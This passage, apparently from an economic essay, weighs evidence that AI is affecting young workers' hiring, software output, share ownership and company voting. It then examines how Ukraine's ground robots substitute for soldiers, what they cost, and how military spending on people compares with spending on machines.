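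The labour share combines everyone's pay, so it could hide large changes for a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such changes in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

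Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to November 2022 levels, the number of young workers was about 19 per cent lower in the exposed groups than in the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap.

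Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, not that they had dismissed more of them. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. It was steady or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, whose tasks are often routine and easy to check. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Young graduates may be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at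 the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

Earlier versions of the study emphasised a different calculation, which adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm. It put the relative decline at 13 per cent and later at 16 per cent. The researchers acknowledge in a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that this calculation now depends more on the exact method used. That weakens the evidence, because a firm shrinking for other reasons may also employ many young programmers. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT.

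Other records also show that the problem is in hiring. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing their jobs any faster.

The Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if such jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups caution that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

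### Studies that find no effect

Danish records let researchers see which employers and workers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Two years after ChatGPT came out, those who used chatbots earned about as much and worked about as many hours as similar workers who didn't. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent.

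Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in the number of young people in exposed occupations, as in the American data. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were doing the work of junior staff, the decline should have been greatest where people used it most.

AI could still be responsible. A firm that doesn't use AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or it might lose customers to a firm that does use AI. In either case, it would have fewer young workers too. The data also end in December 2024, when people mostly used chatbots for help with their own tasks, before there were agents that could complete whole projects.

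Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used newer data from a national survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many people were looking for their first job after university. Their unemployment rate was not clearly higher than in previous summers, and it hadn't clearly risen compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no clear increase in 2026.

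The Budget Lab at Yale has studied whether workers across the economy are moving out of occupations exposed to AI. The lab found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT came out, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 analysis also found no clear link between AI and employment.

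These results and the payroll study conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them were in exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall in that group amounts to only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by 4 per cent. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café also counts as employed, so the unemployment rate would not reflect the change.

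Experienced workers, who earn most of the country's wages, have so far kept their jobs and their pay. If AI is behind the shortfall, it has made it harder for beginners to find work, but it hasn't made an hour of work less valuable to most people who already have a job. Shutting out beginners could still cause trouble later, because people need those first jobs to become experienced workers.

### More code but few extra programs

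Software development is a good place to look for larger effects because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

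At the top of that range, coding activity rose to 2.8 times its earlier level while releases rose to 1.3 times theirs, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have made the programs better. But a company also has to decide what to build, test it, fix the problems and persuade somebody to use it. If people still do this work at their old speed, it limits how much software comes out, however fast an agent writes code.

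An hour spent on these remaining tasks can become more valuable while an hour of writing code becomes less valuable, as in the early stages of Restrepo's model. The result also means that growth in the number of tasks agents complete is a poor measure of growth in economic output.

### Whether people are working less by choice

People could respond to AI by taking more free time, either because they finish their work faster or because they receive more income from what they own. There is little sign that they are doing so. Hiring Lab reports that the average working week in American companies has stayed at around 34 hours for three years. Total hours worked in businesses outside farming were 0.2 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

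In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of Danish workers, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. Some had new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Even people who used chatbots every day worked no fewer hours than similar people who didn't use them.

Employees who finish early can't always go home, because many contracts fix their hours and employers can give them more work. But the more basic reason people keep working is probably that AI has not given most of them an income to live on. A few thousand shareholders at AI companies could have retired at 35 without noticeably changing average working hours. Whether work becomes optional for everyone else depends on how much they own.

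### Who owns shares

In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held no shares, according to Trammell and Patel. In 2025, the richest 1 per cent of households held about half of all household-owned shares, and the richest tenth held nearly nine-tenths, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth. The poorer half held about 1 per cent. The average household in the top 1 per cent therefore owned roughly 2,500 times as much in shares as the average household in the poorer half.

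The typical shareholder is far from able to retire on their shares. In the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances for 2022, the median family that owned shares held about $52,000 worth. Taking out 4 per cent a year would give them $2,080 to spend, about two weeks' pay at $25 an hour. Under the simple rule, a person on that wage stops working once they have $2,000 a week from other sources. To get that from shares at 4 per cent a year, they would need $2.6 million, or 50 times the median holding.

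Faster growth would narrow the gap only for people who already own shares. If share prices rose tenfold, the median shareholding family would have $520,000 in shares. The 42 per cent of families with no shares would gain nothing directly, and starting to buy them would be more expensive.

### From a saver to a company vote

In the future that Christiano described, owners also choose what their companies do, at least in principle. Each ordinary share usually carries a vote to elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. But someone who buys an index fund owns part of the fund, which owns the shares, and the company that manages the fund normally casts the votes.

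Index funds open to the public held a little under a fifth of the US stock market at the end of 2023, according to the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. Pension funds and other large investors often copy an index without using such a fund. The economists Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon included these investors and estimated that portfolios tracking an index made up at least a third of the market in 2021.

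BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage most of the money in American index funds. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that these three managers cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A family with $52,000 in a fund worth $1 trillion owns about one twenty-millionth of it. Some managers now let savers choose from a list of voting policies, such as one that usually supports the directors, but someone else still applies the chosen policy to each vote.

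An asset manager with shares in thousands of companies has to vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year. Many managers have relied on advice from two specialist firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using such firms for its votes at American companies. It turned instead to its own AI system, Proxy IQ, to analyse information from more than 3,000 company meetings.

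This means AI helps choose directors as well as do the companies' work. It might make the votes better informed, since no team of people can read so many documents closely, but it also moves savers even further from the decision. A fund manager could also use a model to decide how to vote on the directors of the company that built it, and few savers would know.

### Anthropic's sale of shares

Millidge argues that index investors often miss the fastest growth of new companies. Anthropic, a recent example, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The price rose by 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

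The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion that September. Its value rose about 24-fold in the 20 months before the sale. Each share gained less than that, because Anthropic issued new shares to raise money during that period. Most of the gain went to the founders, employees with shares, venture capital funds and large companies such as Amazon and Google.

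People with index funds did get a little of it. Trammell and Patel point out that public companies can own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Anyone whose fund held Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, indirectly owned a small piece of Anthropic. But both companies are so large that even a huge gain on Anthropic would raise their own value by a much smaller percentage.

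How soon an index fund can buy shares in a newly listed company depends on the index it follows. Under the 2025 rules, a company could join the S&P 500 only after twelve months of trading and four quarters that added up to a profit, so a fund that follows that index couldn't buy Anthropic shares before November 2027. Some broader indexes could add a very large company within days or weeks. Index funds also usually count only the shares that are free to trade, and Anthropic's offer covered about 5 per cent of the company.

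Waiting can also protect people from paying too much. According to Fortune, Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, and by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price. Someone who bought at the end of the first day was then up by about 24 per cent, but had been at a loss a few days earlier. Nobody yet knows whether people who buy late will do well, but they have missed the 24-fold rise that came before the sale.

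### Funds and accounts that make citizens owners

A state can make people owners even if they have no savings, as Norway does with its oil fund. Alaska's fund had about $80 billion in 2025, or roughly $110,000 for each resident. The United States has also begun to set up investment accounts for children, called Trump accounts. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into index funds of American companies, and the child normally can't withdraw it before turning 18.

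The table compares these schemes with full-time pay at $25 an hour, or $52,000 a year. Norway's government aims to spend about 3 per cent of its fund each year, and the table applies the same rate to the children's accounts. Alaska's figure is the dividend residents usually receive.

| Scheme | Capital per person | Income per person each year | Compared with a $52,000 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | over $300,000 | about $9,000 | 17% |
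| Alaska's fund | about $110,000 | $1,000 to $2,000 | 2% to 4% |
| US children's accounts, at birth | $1,000 | $30 | less than 0.1% |

To replace the whole wage by paying out 3 per cent a year, a fund would need about $1.7 million per person, nearly six times what Norway has. The $9,000 helps pay for public services instead of going to Norwegians in cash, and no citizen can sell a share of the fund.

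The children's accounts belong to individuals, but they are very small. If the investments grow by 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years, or a little over three weeks' full-time pay. At the 20 per cent return in the earlier example of fast growth, it would become about $26,600. But other people's investments would grow just as fast, so the child's share of all capital wouldn't rise.

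Families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a 7 per cent annual return, a child whose parents add the full amount every year would have about $173,000 at 18, roughly 50 times as much as a child with only the government's money. The accounts give nearly every child in those years a first investment, but they may do more for families who already have money to invest.

Income from a public fund also depends on politics. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a deficit in Alaska's budget, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022, although the fund still had plenty of money. The state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Residents with jobs could manage without the other half, but anyone living entirely on such a payment would have lost half their income.

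Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, thinks payments are the wrong priority. In an essay that Irwin and Brown quote, he argues that governments should use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. A citizen who depends on a dividend can't choose who pays it. But Sperling's plan would deliberately keep people working, and governments would have to keep paying for that work even if machines could do it more cheaply.

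## Records of machines and soldiers in the war in Ukraine

If machines are making it less worthwhile for people to fight, the war in Ukraine should be one of the first places where we see it. Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022 with a much larger population to recruit from than Ukraine, and both armies now use millions of drones. Ukraine also counts how often uncrewed ground vehicles, which are wheeled or tracked robots driven remotely or by software, do jobs that soldiers used to do. Most of them carry supplies to the front or bring back the wounded.

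### Supply runs by ground robots

Ukraine's defence ministry logs these missions in DELTA, the army's digital combat system. Ukrinform, the state news agency, published the totals for the first eleven months of 2026 in *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026). The table shows some of these totals and their daily averages.

| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Missions per day |
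|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,395 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has slightly corrected its mission counts for some months. It first reported 25,143 missions for August, in *Robots at work* (2026), and 31,398 for October. The eleven months total 203,019 missions, and the ministry says robots took the place of soldiers more than 200,000 times.

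The ministry benefits from showing that its robot programme works, and army units benefit from reporting as many missions as they can. According to *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026), units receive points for each mission that they can exchange for drones, more robots and other equipment. Specialists at Brave1, a state body that supports military technology, check the reports. These checks make invented missions less likely, but they don't establish whether a soldier would otherwise have made the trip. Some robots probably go where no commander would have sent a person.

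Part of the growth also comes from more units reporting. The number of units that report missions rose from 117 to 230 in about the first five months of the year, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. Units averaged about 64 missions each in January and 61 in May, so the average unit did not use robots more than before. Some of the new units may have just received their first robots, while others may have had them for months and only recently started reporting.

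Since then the monthly total has more than doubled again, though growth in the daily average slowed from 17 per cent in September to 7 per cent in October and less than 5 per cent in November.

Nearly all the early missions carried supplies. When the count began in December 2025, the ministry verified 4,300 supply missions and only about 60 evacuations in two weeks, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). A robot can carry 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, the ministry reports in *Machines instead of people* (2026). A soldier carrying 25 kilograms on foot would need about ten trips to move as much, so a robot can spare several people a dangerous walk.

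### The shortage of soldiers

Ukraine uses robots partly because it can't find enough people. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that frontline units often had 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they were supposed to have, and some had only 30 per cent. In some places no more than 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. The average frontline soldier was between 43 and 45 years old.

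In January 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000 people. Fedorov's figures embarrassed his government, so he had little reason to exaggerate them, although they also helped him argue for more machines.

Ukraine's government has to count a soldier as costing more than his pay. Higher wages may bring in some volunteers, but many of the men hiding from conscription would not serve at any wage the state could afford. Supply work is especially hard to staff because crews have to use the same routes to the front repeatedly, and aerial drones watch those routes.

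### How much work the robots have taken over

The best-known estimate comes from Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander in Ukraine's Third Army Corps. In November 2026 he told the Ukrainian broadcaster Hromadske that robots handled about 80 per cent of the corps' frontline supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Mykola Zinkevych, who leads the corps' unit of armed ground robots, said that in an offensive that autumn robots did up to 80 per cent of supply tasks and 90 per cent of evacuations, and in effect replaced about 6,000 infantry, according to 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026).

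Both men know the work first-hand, but they serve in a corps that is famous for its robots and wants more of them. Ukraine's government also gains from the publicity. The New York Times' *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same* reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy hopes to sell Ukrainian systems abroad or trade them for weapons. The ministry's count can't confirm the 80 per cent figure, because it doesn't include the trips people still make.

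Other parts of the army probably rely on robots much less. The corps' commander, Andriy Biletskyi, argued that units which actively use robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80 per cent fewer later, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In September the corps aimed to replace about a third of its frontline personnel by the end of the year. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) stresses that this is the goal of one corps and that the armed forces as a whole have set no such target. Trenches, rubble and buildings can stop a robot, and the enemy can jam its radio.

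Robots do far more carrying than fighting. A co-founder of Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the army, said in July that only "a very small number" had combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). The statement is more believable because a manufacturer would normally prefer to advertise its machines' use in combat.

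### The assault by 28 armed robots

In late October 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent a large group of armed robots, without infantry, towards Russian positions near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* reports that eighteen robots carried two anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers for suppressing fire, and eight carried explosives to set off inside the Russian positions.

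Russian forces kept the robots from taking the position by using large numbers of small attack drones and dropping explosives from the air. Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones "won this time". Most of what outsiders know about the attack, including the number of robots, comes from Russian Telegram channels. The people who run these channels like to report victories, but they also called the attack a worrying development.

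Machines have captured ground without infantry on a small scale. In April, according to UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian president's office announced that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian losses. In May, a Ukrainian brigade attacked with three robots. One drew the defenders' attention while another drove 300 kilograms of explosives up to their shelter. In January, three Russian soldiers near Lyman had surrendered to a ground robot, probably the first such surrender, according to the Lowy Institute.

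A robot can also stop an enemy from walking into a position. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine fields army of robots as Russia falls back on horses* reports that one with a machine gun held its post for about 45 days while its operator stayed under cover. But holding captured ground also means searching cellars, repairing trenches, guarding prisoners and noticing when something looks wrong, and today's ground robots can't do most of that.

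The corps' largest success that autumn, Operation Vivaldi, needed people for this reason. The corps claims to have retaken 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements in the operation, which was also near Lyman. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground, according to *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026). They could ride in because Ukraine had first suppressed the Russian drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, noted that the armoured vehicles reached heavy fortifications without coming under drone attack, according to *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026).

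In one autumn, on one part of the front, crewed vehicles got through in an operation where Russian drones were absent, and robots failed in another where drones were present. Control of the air just above the battlefield seems to have mattered more than whether the attackers were human. Two operations can't establish this firmly, because the defences may also have differed.

The Ukrainian corps lost no infantry in the failed attack, so it can try again much more easily than if the attack had killed 28 soldiers.

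### What soldiers and robots cost

By early June, Ukrainian units had received 1,028 ground robots worth 487,203,212 hryvnias through the army's online marketplace. That is about 474,000 hryvnias each, or roughly $10,400 at the exchange rate of early November. A small attack drone usually costs around $500.

Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias, about $330,000, to the family of a soldier killed in the war. In 2025, a frontline soldier could earn up to about 120,000 hryvnias a month, so a year's pay could cost as much as three robots. The government also offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a bonus of 1 million hryvnias that year for a one-year contract, roughly the price of two robots.

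Russia has also had to pay volunteers a lot. In 2025, a man who signed up in Moscow could get 1.9 million roubles from the city and 400,000 from the federal government (nearly $30,000 in total). The Russian economist Vladislav Inozemtsev calculated in 2024 that the family of a 35-year-old who served for a year and was then killed would receive about 14.5 million roubles ($150,000) in pay and compensation. Ukraine pays more than twice that for a death alone. Russia therefore saves less money than Ukraine when it replaces a soldier with a machine, and it has more people it can recruit.

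The death payment and the price of a robot give a rough test of when Ukraine saves money by sending the machine. Suppose a robot lasts for *n* supply runs. Each run then uses up 474,000/*n* hryvnias' worth of robot. If a soldier on the same run would die with probability *p*, the expected death payment is 15,000,000 × *p*. The two are equal when

*p* = 474,000 / (15,000,000 × *n*)

which is about 1 in 32 for a robot that survives a single run.

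| Runs before the robot is lost | Cost of the robot per run | Risk of death at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,400 | 1 in 32 |
| 3 | $3,500 | 1 in 95 |
| 9 | $1,160 | 1 in 285 |
| 30 | $350 | 1 in 950 |

How long robots last varies a great deal, and the ministry's mission count doesn't give an average. *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that by late August, Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. If exactly 22,000 robots had carried out the 203,019 missions recorded up to November, each would have made about nine on average. This is a rough estimate, and the true number could be higher or lower, because some of the ordered robots had not arrived, other robots were left over from 2025, and robots also make uncounted trips.

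If each robot lasts nine runs, it saves money when a soldier would face more than a 1 in 285 chance of dying on the same trip. Someone who made such a trip every day would have about a 10 per cent chance of dying within a month. The table slightly understates the cost of robots because it leaves out their operators' pay and the lost cargo. But it also leaves out the cost of wounded soldiers, who far outnumber those killed, and one robot carries as much as several people.

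Even if Russia destroyed all 28 robots used in the assault near Lyman, they would have cost 13.3 million hryvnias at the same average price, less than the payment for one dead soldier. Armed robots and their weapons cost more than the average, so the actual cost may have equaled two or three such payments. An infantry attack on the same position could easily have killed more than two or three people.

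Zinkevych's unit attacked a Russian trench in the Kharkiv region with machines in 2025 because, he said, "robots don't bleed". He told The New York Times that the army had already lost soldiers trying to storm the trench.

### People who work behind the machines

A person drives most of these robots by radio or optical fibre, watching the feed from the robot's camera, so most are not examples of AI doing a soldier's work. Aerial drones often provide a second view, and a single robot may then need one person to drive it and another to fly the drone.

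A Ukrainian corps carried out an attack with no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, but its press service pointed out that dozens of people had worked on the operation. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* lists them as planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers. The ministry's count and the commanders' estimates don't include such people, so these figures can't show whether each robot needs fewer operators than it did a year ago.

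This matters for Christiano's claim, which concerns people's time as well as their safety. Suppose two soldiers would need three hours to carry a load to a position on foot. If a driver, a drone pilot and a mechanic each spend two hours delivering it by robot instead, the delivery still takes six hours of people's time. It is much safer, and the robot may bring four to six times as much as the two soldiers could. But the army saves time only if it needed the extra supplies, or if one operator learns to manage several robots.

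Zinkevych himself served in an infantry unit that stormed trenches, then took a job planning operations carried out by machines. He still works full-time on the war.

Software helps operators spot targets, according to the Lowy Institute. On some small attack drones, the pilot picks a target and software steers for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A crew that needed about seven drones for a hit would then need one or two, so each hour of a pilot's work achieves several times as much.

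Hills and trees block radio signals to ground robots more than to aircraft, which is one reason the robots' makers are adding AI. *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Hanzha, 2026) cites a report in the German newspaper Bild that some ground robots can carry out certain tasks by themselves. In a tactic that the Third Army Corps calls Griffin, a large drone drops a ground robot more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, and 24 Kanal reports that the robot then makes its own way to the target. People still choose the target and send the robot, and driving to a known place is much simpler than deciding whom to attack or when to retreat.

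Remote control makes armies dependent on whoever owns the communications system. Reuters found that many of the drones and other machines in Operation Vivaldi relied on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite network. Although Ukraine may have needed fewer infantry for the operation, it depended on a private American company to keep the service running.

### Why armies still recruit people

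The war remains dangerous for the soldiers whom machines have not replaced. Ukrinform's *Сили оборони в листопаді встановили рекорд за кількістю верифікованих уражень* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that its forces killed or wounded more than 51,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026, a record. The figure comes from the same points programme as the robot missions, so units gain from reporting more hits, and two units could both claim the same soldier. Even if the true number were half as large, about 25,000 Russian soldiers would have been killed or wounded that month.

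Russian officials reported more than 400,000 new contract soldiers in 2025, or about 35,000 a month. By Ukraine's count, Russia lost soldiers faster than it recruited them that year, though many of the wounded return to duty. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January 2026 that the war had killed up to 325,000 Russian soldiers and between 100,000 and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers.

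Machines cause much of this harm. Aerial drones make it dangerous to move within many kilometres of the front, so armies want robots for supply runs. But both sides still send people forward, because people can do things there that robots can't. The New York Times concluded, in an article that Deccan Herald also published, that "manpower remains the most decisive factor on the battlefield" and that a war fought mostly by robots seemed far away.

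Other European governments are preparing for a war that needs people. Several have brought back some form of compulsory service or extended it:

- Latvia brought back conscription in 2024, after Lithuania in 2015 and Sweden in 2018.
- Denmark began to include women in its draft lottery in July 2025 and decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven.
- Croatia's parliament voted in October 2025 to restore compulsory training, which lasts two months.
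- Germany has required 18-year-old men to fill in a questionnaire about military service since January 2026. Service remains voluntary, but parliament could vote for a draft if too few people sign up. The government wants about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, compared with roughly 183,000 in 2025.

France chose a paid ten-month service for volunteers instead. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in November 2025, aiming to attract 50,000 young people a year by 2035.

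These decisions show what governments expect to need over the next decade, and they could be wrong. Building barracks and training reserves takes years, so governments have to plan before they know how good machines will be. They may also want conscripts for jobs that machines will take over later than infantry work, such as guarding railways or repairing drones. But after watching Ukraine replace soldiers with machines for four years, these governments have concluded that they need more soldiers and more machines.

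NATO members' military budgets are growing, and in June 2025 nearly all of them agreed to raise core military spending to 3.5 per cent of national output by 2035. Cheap drones have not led them to spend less. This fits Trammell's account of contest goods, but fear of Russia would probably have pushed spending up anyway.

### Spending on uncrewed forces in the United States and China

The United States spends far more on people than on machines that replace them. In its budget request for 2026, the Department of Defense listed autonomous and remotely operated systems separately for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion for them. It spends about $180 billion a year on military pay and benefits, roughly 13 times as much. In 2025 it raised the pay of its most junior soldiers by 14.5 per cent to help with recruitment.

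Aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion of the American request and ground vehicles for $210 million. At the average price in Ukraine's marketplace, the 22,000 ground robots that Ukraine ordered by August would cost about $230 million. Ukraine is therefore spending about as much on ground robots as the United States requested, with an economy less than a hundredth the size, probably because it has an urgent shortage of infantry and the United States does not. The American figure covers one year and excludes some of what crewed units spend on drones.

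China doesn't publish what it spends on uncrewed forces. Its official military budget for 2025, which isn't broken down by type of weapon, was 1.78 trillion yuan (about $250 billion), 7.2 per cent more than in 2024. At a parade in Beijing that September, the army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. It still has about 2 million people on active duty. In recent years its recruiters have focused on university students and graduates, partly because the army wants people who can operate complicated equipment.
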